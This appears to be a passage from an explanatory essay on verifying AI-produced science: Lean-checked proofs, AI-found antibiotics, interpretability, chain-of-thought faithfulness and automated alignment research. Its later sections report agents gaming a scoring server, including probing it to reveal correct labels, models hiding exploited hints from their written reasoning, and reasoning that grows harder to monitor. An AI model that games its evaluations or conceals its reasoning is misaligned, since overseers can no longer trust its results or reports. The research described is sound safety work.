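A theorem's hypotheses need the same attention. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved that a singularity can form with no force at all. A headline about "solving Navier–Stokes" would fit both results, but the second is stronger because zero counts as a smooth force.

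Auditing a statement is fairly easy when all its definitions come from Mathlib, where human experts have checked them. Otherwise it can be much harder. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. That is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, like the zero in the Fermat example, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

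*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a poorly run campaign to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Unchecked definitions, for example, could cause such damage because every later theorem that used them would inherit their mistakes.

The Lean code released with a paper sometimes omits the main theorem. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems in what Xena counts as 722 papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that never stated the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but readers who saw the code alongside a paper could easily have assumed that it did.

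### How people checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof came without a paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, so people had no written argument to judge and had to rely on the formal check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes what volunteers did in the first day.

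| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Compiled it on dozens of separate occasions and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools |
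| Is the proof valid? | Ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several other checkers |

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with them.

A proof can also pass the checker without establishing its theorem if it adds an axiom that assumes the result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms and that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that helped produce the proof. This overlap is less of a concern because the checkers are ordinary programs and many other people ran them.

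The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that the number of bugs people found in the kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to.

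The usual protection against a bug in a checker is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. They could still share a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Breitner built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof. Anyone who still doubts the result would have to doubt either the short statement in Mathlib or foundations that nearly all other mathematics shares.

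### Proofs in ordinary language

AI systems also write informal proofs, in prose and formulas, which can look convincing but be wrong. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code. Aaronson observed in November that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but none with one had.

That record is only modest evidence for Lean. Of the roughly 400 papers in the October release without Lean code, three were retracted, a rate of less than 1%. At that rate, we would expect about two retractions among the 290 results with code, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in ten. A better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign.

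Without a formal check, experts have to read each argument closely. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) checked arguments by GPT-5, a leading model at the time, in this way. They wrote five simple new conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, the study of finding the best choice among many combinations. For each problem, they gave the model one or two related papers but withheld the conjecture. GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems, and on one of them it derived a different bound that refuted the conjecture. It failed on a problem that required combining results from two papers. On the hardest problem, it proposed the algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but couldn't analyse it correctly.

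A year later, *OEIS Open* (2026) tested AI systems on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, all stated in Lean so a computer could grade the answers. The systems resolved 147 on a budget of $50 per conjecture. With $200 per conjecture, the best models resolved 43% to 44% of a random sample, which implies about 216 of the full set. The success rate kept rising with spending.

The two tests are not directly comparable, because the problems were different and many of the conjectures about sequences may have been open only because few people had tried them. Machine grading also shifts the risk of error from the proofs to the formal statements. An earlier project had used AI to translate the conjectures into Lean, so if a translation made a conjecture easier than the original, a proof of the easier version would count as a success.

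A paper's written argument may be wrong even when its main theorem has a valid Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, but it did not support the argument the model had been given.

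Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One lemma bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they conclude that the paper needs ordinary peer review. That seems right for anyone who wants to reuse the lemma, because nobody has formally checked the paper's version.

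### Certainty without understanding

The Unique Games Conjecture is an extreme case of a result that people could trust before they understood it. It implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast algorithm can do so. OpenAI released a proof with a Lean certificate on 6 October, and Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had understood the proof yet.

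Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It relied on a new recursive code that she called "some alien craziness", and it cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central component was supposed to do, and the model pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

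Some of this difficulty came from bad writing. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a commentator who says a colleague asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. A clearer paper would give specialists a better chance of learning from the construction, though the construction would be just as strange.

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Computer scientists have shown that many problems are hard to approximate if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, and a machine-checked proof of the conjecture would make those results unconditional. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would do the same for the many theorems in number theory that assume it.

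They cannot yet use the method. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which lets people see why the theorem is true and apply its ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution has to be both, so OpenAI had given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not clearly a solution.

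This is partly a disagreement about what "solution" means. A machine-checked proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who cannot follow the proof doesn't know which hypotheses are essential or whether the same approach would work on a related problem, so they have to start from scratch on the next theorem.

Understanding also comes in degrees. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three results announced on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. The first, a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, had both a human-readable proof and a Lean version.

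The unforced Navier–Stokes proof, which came second, also has a Lean version. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution in which the flow repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. They then proved that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. Specialists had thought this strategy might work, so they can already see what kind of proof it is, although the paper still needs a proper rewrite.

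The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as code. It seemed to draw on large parts of modern number theory and geometry, but nobody had yet worked out its strategy. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas.

### Why proof does not settle empirical claims

The Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations, and no real fluid reaches infinite speed. The equations are for a continuous, incompressible fluid, and those assumptions would fail long before the speed got that high. In a post that predates both proofs, Tao (2026) said that such a result would not radically change weather or climate modeling, because modelers already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do.

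A formal proof can help with the mathematical part of an empirical argument. For example, someone could use Lean to check the inequality that lets researchers multiply e-values. But Lean could not check POPPER's assumption that its language models had never read about the data they were testing.

A proof can add little when the doubt is about an empirical claim, such as whether the antibiotic A1 works. A chemist could prove in Lean that if A1 blocks alanine racemase, and if the gonorrhoea bacterium cannot grow without that enzyme, then A1 stops the bacterium growing. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, but this would give no more reason to believe that the drug works, because the two premises could still be false and only experiments can test them.

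## Recovering the reasons after the fact

After a network picked the compound A1, biologists searched for its target and found that it blocks alanine racemase. Scientists can look for explanations of other opaque claims too. They can study what the AI proposed, fit a simpler model to its outputs, look inside the network, or read the reasons it gives. The first method can show why a claim is true, which sometimes matters to regulators as well as scientists. The others try to show why the AI made the claim. Each recovered explanation is a new claim that could be false, so it needs its own test.

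### Working out how an antibiotic works

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network ranked halicin, a compound that had been investigated as a diabetes treatment, 89th in a library of about 6,000 compounds. Laboratory tests showed that it kills many kinds of bacteria. The training data contained nothing about mechanisms, so the team had to work out separately how halicin kills bacteria.

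To find a drug's target, biologists often begin by growing bacteria in the drug until some become resistant, then read the survivors' DNA, because the mutations tend to lie in or near the gene for the target. After 30 days, no halicin-resistant bacteria had appeared. The team instead measured which genes became more or less active when bacteria met the drug, and found that genes for movement quickly became less active. Earlier research had linked poor movement to a disturbance of the proton motive force, a store of energy that bacteria maintain across their inner membrane as a difference in acidity and a difference in voltage. The team suspected that halicin destroys the difference in acidity, and tested predictions of that hypothesis.

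| Test | What should happen if halicin destroys the acidity difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the growth medium more alkaline | Halicin becomes less potent | It did |
| Add a dye that glows less as the membrane voltage rises | The glow fades, because cells raise the voltage to compensate | It faded at once, and more at higher doses |
| Add tetracycline, which needs the acidity difference to enter cells | The two drugs weaken each other | They did |
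| Add kanamycin, which mostly needs the voltage | The two drugs strengthen each other | They did |

These results are persuasive because other explanations predict different ones. A drug that simply tore holes in the membrane would have made the dye glow more brightly, as the antibiotic polymyxin B did in the same experiment. It would also be a strange coincidence if halicin weakened tetracycline and strengthened kanamycin for an unrelated reason.

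The explanation is still incomplete. A 2024 study, *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin*, did obtain resistant bacteria, whose mutations were mainly in genes for protein synthesis, transport and nitroreduction. In nitroreduction, bacteria chemically alter nitro groups, and halicin has one. But Stokes and colleagues had already tested bacteria that lacked two genes involved in this reaction and found them just as sensitive to halicin, so it is unclear how nitroreduction fits with the rest of the account. Four years is a short time in this field. Companies have sold nitrofuran antibiotics since the 1940s, yet very little is known about how they work, according to *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics*.

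Abaucin was easier to explain. Jon Stokes's group at McMaster University found it in 2023, also with a neural network. It kills *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that resists many existing drugs. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group worked out its mechanism. This time resistant bacteria did appear, with mutations just in front of the gene for LolF, a protein that helps carry lipoproteins from the inner membrane to the outer one. Measurements of gene activity then confirmed that abaucin disrupts this transport. Nobody has yet determined the structure of the transport system in *A. baumannii*, so exactly how abaucin interferes with it is uncertain.

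Stokes's group later found enterololin by ordinary laboratory screening of about 11,000 molecules, though people sometimes list it among the antibiotics that AI discovered. It acts on a related system in *E. coli* and might treat flare-ups of Crohn's disease. The group used AI afterwards to help explain how it works. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, DiffDock, a model that predicts how small molecules fit into proteins, took a couple of minutes to predict that enterololin binds to a group of transport proteins called LolCDE. The group then grew resistant bacteria and found their mutations in the genes for those proteins. Measurements of gene activity, and an experiment that reduced production of the suspected target, also supported the prediction.

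Stokes told McMaster University that a thorough study of this kind can take up to two years and cost around $2 million, whereas this one took six months and cost $60,000. The AI's share of that saving is unclear because the group already suspected LolCDE before running DiffDock, according to ContagionLive (2025). The group therefore used the model to refine a good guess rather than to search the whole bacterium for a target.

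Some of enterololin's behaviour remains unexplained too. The group described it as specific to one family of bacteria, but it is also moderately active against a species that has the same kind of transport system but belongs to a different family. Gartrell and colleagues conclude that the drug's range probably depends on how similar the target protein is across species, not on the family as such. This correction gives microbiologists a way to predict which harmless gut bacteria the drug might also kill.

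### Imitating the network with a simpler model

Researchers can know what halicin does to a bacterium without knowing what the network responded to in halicin's structure. To investigate the network's response, they can build a surrogate, which Mizrahi defines as an algorithm trained to approximate a black box's predictions so that people can interpret them. LIME, one of the methods the EMA names, does this for a single prediction. A researcher makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs them through the network, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients suggest which features raised or lowered the score.

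Overall agreement with a network is a poor measure of how well a surrogate explains it when the interesting cases are rare. The search for gonorrhoea drugs produced 213 candidates from about 6 million compounds. A surrogate that rejected every compound would match that outcome more than 99.99% of the time, but it would be wrong about all 213 candidates.

Even a surrogate that reproduces a model's outputs may reach them for different reasons than the model does. Cynthia Rudin raises this objection in her 2019 paper against explaining black boxes. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple surrogate to the scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replied that the journalists had assumed too simple a relationship between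 age and the score, and that COMPAS might not use race once age and criminal record are properly accounted for. Because the code is secret, the surrogate could not establish whether COMPAS uses race.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer could exploit this weakness. They built a classifier that judged real people by their race but switched to a harmless rule whenever it received the kind of artificial record these methods generate. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless rule. The same problem could arise by accident in chemistry. If many of the altered copies are molecules that could not exist, the network's scores for them may be a poor guide to how it scores real ones.

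Laboratory tests can help show whether such an explanation is any good. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong, Zheng and colleagues, from the same MIT group that later found A1, used a search algorithm instead of a surrogate. For compounds that their network scored highly, the algorithm looked for a small part of the molecule that accounted for the score. They then tested 283 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*. A disproportionate share of the active compounds came from families that shared one of these parts, and one family also worked against resistant bacteria in mice. The parts identified by the algorithm were therefore related to real antibiotic activity as well as to the network's scores.

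### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity directly. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. So researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activity as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands. They then try to work out what each feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

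In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou applied this method to a protein language model, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Many of the features corresponded to things biologists already knew about, such as binding sites. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern that occurs in a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein that had no such pattern according to Swiss-Prot, a widely used database. Simon and Zou checked another database, InterPro, and found the pattern listed for that protein.

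This finding, obtained from inside a network and then checked, is real but small. Others had already recorded the pattern, and the check compared two databases without any experiment on the protein. The finding suggests how biologists could use the method on proteins that no database describes well, though they would have to confirm the predictions in a laboratory.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, also published in 2025, describes a more ambitious test with chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve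 positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the experiment tested whether people could use what the researchers had found, which few interpretability studies do.

The main weakness of these methods is that people have to decide what a feature means. Someone who looks at the 20 proteins that activate a feature most strongly may see a pattern that does not hold for the next 200. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking whether they can predict the feature's response to new inputs, or whether strengthening the feature changes the network's output as expected.

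### Reading the AI's own reasons

The easiest way to recover a language model's reasons is to ask it, but its answer may be false. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) gives a simple example, in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

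Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Because this text may influence the answer, it is more promising than an explanation written afterwards. To test how much it leaves out, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

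*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, across 12 models, the written reasoning acknowledged a hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and they depended on how the researchers graded the reasoning. Switching from one grading method to another lowered the rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81% to 72% but raised the best model's rate from 90% to 98%.

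The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for because they had planted it. When a model proposes a drug target, nobody knows in advance what influenced it, so nobody can count what its explanation omits. The 70% figure is therefore not a good estimate of the chance that an AI's stated reasons for a scientific hypothesis are complete.

Omissions can be much more common when a model has learned to exploit a flaw in its training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint marked as correct. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the experiments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for research agents, which developers often train to achieve a high score.

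Written reasoning is still worth reading, even though it may be incomplete. Epoch AI's researchers caught Fable 5 inflating its score, partly because they read its transcript. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. An admission of cheating in the transcript is strong evidence against a result, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence for it.

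There is some reason to expect the important steps of difficult reasoning to appear in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a long, hard problem requires working memory. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it has to keep intermediate results somewhere, and it can keep them in the written steps. Korbak and colleagues also warn that this opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning by reading it might be fragile.

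That warning now looks justified. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how OpenAI's methods of building models affect their ability to reason without writing anything down and to control what their written reasoning contains. Unwritten reasoning improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and some changes to the network's design improved it further. Control over written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers conclude that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

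Better text prediction is a large part of what makes a model more capable, so developers are unlikely to give it up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a link between better prediction and less monitorable reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. The post also notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model, which passes information through the same layers of its network repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes a word. Safety researchers had already said in September that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote both the 2025 warning and the November study.

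A validator who reads a newer model's short explanation might not see most of the steps the model used to solve the problem. An older model that could not solve a problem without writing down its steps had to show at least some of them.

### How to test a recovered explanation

Fitting what people already know is a weak test of an explanation, for the same reason that a theory gets less credit for fitting data after the fact than for predicting them. A validator should look for a prediction that nobody has checked yet and that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong.

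It is easy to neglect how often a prediction would come true under rival explanations. If a prediction has a 90% chance of coming true when the explanation is right, and a 60% chance under the rivals, success multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by only 1.5, compared with 9 if the chance under the rivals is 10%. Many drugs that harm a bacterium might make it swim less, so halicin's effect on the genes for movement was useful mainly as a clue, and the dye and the two antibiotics provided the real tests.

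Chemists can often test an explanation of how a drug works by changing the molecule. Fendiline, which doctors have used for heart conditions, also kills some bacteria whose outer membrane is weakened. Gartrell and colleagues describe how chemists made its two mirror-image forms separately and found that one was four times as potent as the other. Proteins usually distinguish between mirror images because the molecule has to fit a particular shape, so the difference suggested that fendiline acts on a protein and does not just damage membranes in general. The chemists then attached a probe to the drug to capture whatever it bound to, and recovered the protein LolF.

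The antibiotic lolamicin provides weaker support. Chemists had added an amine group to earlier versions of the drug and found that these versions no longer acted well on their target. A computer model of the binding site later gave a possible reason, which is that the surrounding parts of the protein favour groups that repel water. This makes the model more believable, but the chemists already knew the result. It would be more convincing if the model predicted which new version would bind better, and the chemists then made that version and confirmed the prediction.

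These experiments test an explanation of the drug, but to test an explanation of why an AI chose it, researchers have to change the AI's input. If the explanation given is that a particular dataset led the model to propose a target, they can remove the dataset and rerun the model, many times if its answers vary. If the model proposes the same target just as often, the dataset was probably not the reason, although it could have been one of several reasons, with the others sufficient without it. This test doesn't require access to the network's internals.

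Researchers can also test the method that produced the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues examined maps that show which parts of an image most affected a network's output. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned. Some methods still produced almost the same maps, which mostly traced edges in the image. Anyone who expected the network to attend to an object's outline would have found those maps reasonable. Like the negative controls that Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend, this check shows how often a method gives a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain.

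### When a false explanation is worse than none

People tend to trust an AI more when it explains itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

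Expertise may not be enough to protect people from misleading AI predictions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Their diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI, and predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced that by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. These were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted them to the problem, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose slightly, with or without explanations.

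These studies mostly concern quick judgements about single cases, and a scientist who works on a claim for months has more time to notice that an explanation is false. But a false explanation can also convince her that she doesn't need to do that work. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, only 14% of those that passed a single test worked. Without explanations for the candidates, a laboratory would know that it needed a second test. Suppose instead that an AI supplies a plausible but worthless rationale for each candidate, and the laboratory believes that this has raised the base rate from 1% to 10%. It will then expect 64% of the candidates that passed to work, when the true figure is still 14%, and may decide not to run a second test.

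A false explanation can do harm even when the claim is true. If biologists had wrongly concluded that A1 blocks some other enzyme, the drug would still kill gonorrhoea. But they would be watching for resistance mutations in the wrong gene, and chemists trying to improve the drug might preserve a part of the molecule that does nothing.

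## Automated alignment research judged by a measured score

AI systems now do some of the research into whether other AI systems will behave safely. A wrong conclusion in this research could do far more damage than a wrong explanation of how a drug works. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers design training methods, write tests for faults such as deception, and look for ways to supervise models more capable than themselves.

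Some of these projects produce a score that shows whether they worked. An AI agent can then try hundreds of methods and keep the one that scores best, much as the antibiotic team kept the compounds that stopped bacteria growing. Relying on alignment research done by AI is easiest to justify in these projects, because the score can partly replace the agent's reasons for trying a method.

### How much AI research AI now does

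OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026), as cited in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

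The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, but that measures usage rather than the quality of the work. Some interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

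Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", which it put at 26% in September, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the figure rests partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of that conclusion on trust.

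These figures cover AI research in general. For alignment research, the best evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

If AI systems become much more capable than people, the people supervising them will sometimes give them wrong feedback. Researchers study this problem today by having a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the researcher has to train the strong model as well as possible from those labels without seeing the right answers.

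In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to AI agents. Their main task used pairs of chatbot replies, and the models had to say which reply was better. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the strong model scores 75. It has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model is no better than the weak model.

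Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. On the scale of the example, the researchers' result would be a rise from 60 to 64.6, and the agents' would be a rise from 60 to 79.4.

The agents had two advantages in this comparison. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. The agents could also invent new methods, whereas the people tuned existing ones. The difference in results is large even allowing for these advantages.

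Some of the agents' methods were unusual, but people could read them. One, which Wen and colleagues describe as "alien", checked whether examples the strong model treated as similar had the same weak label. It combined this with other signs that a label was reliable, trained the strong model on the best half of the examples, and scored 0.75. The team says understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than proposing them would have. Opacity was therefore a smaller problem than in the antibiotic search, although the team expects ideas to become harder to verify if developers optimise only for results.

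The team then applied two of the ideas from the chat task to mathematics and coding, adjusting their settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse, because it depended on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor on code.

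Only one of the agents' methods has been tested at production scale so far, and its gains did not carry over. When the team used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance rose by half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial apparently did not test the method that reached 0.97. The team suspects, perhaps rightly, that the trial used too crude a way of asking the larger model for its preferences.

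### How the agents gamed the score

The agents never had direct access to the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR, and they could do this as often as they liked. They found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and chose that answer.
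- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
- Some trained the same model with many random starting points, kept the luckiest version and built on it.
- Some changed their answer to one test question, left the others alone and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

If the server reports scores precisely enough, an agent could use the last trick to learn every label in a test of 1,000 two-choice questions by submitting 1,001 sets of predictions. The agents used it only on the few questions they were least sure about.

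Anthropic detected such entries and disqualified them. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found others after the system was patched, so the researchers may have missed some. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Even without cheating, the agents could keep whichever method happened to do best on the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test data into validation data, which is used to choose between methods. The European Medicines Agency would ask a drug company in that position for a completely new test set. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence, because the agents developed the idea on chat data and so could not have fitted it to quirks of the mathematics questions.

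However, new data do not always expose a shortcut. The team had also set aside harder mathematics and coding questions, and some of the shortcuts worked on those too because both sets contained the same patterns. Two laboratory tests that share a flaw have the same weakness.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment had stronger protections. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and then tried again.

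Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed. The team combined these shares with a geometric mean, which stopped agents from scoring well by improving one benchmark while ignoring another. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

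| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text-adventure games |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | A new incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% | A setting where the model uses tools |
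| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | A new type of disguise |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | A new kind of scene, with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% | A different regulation from the same benchmark |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | Different games from the same benchmark |
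| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback |

The operating system prevented the agents from accessing the hidden tests. On all ten, the method that led the agents' own leaderboard beat the untrained model. Chance alone would produce that result only about once in a thousand times, so the methods clearly had a real effect. But beating an untrained model is a low standard, and some hidden tests closely resembled the ones the agents had optimised for.

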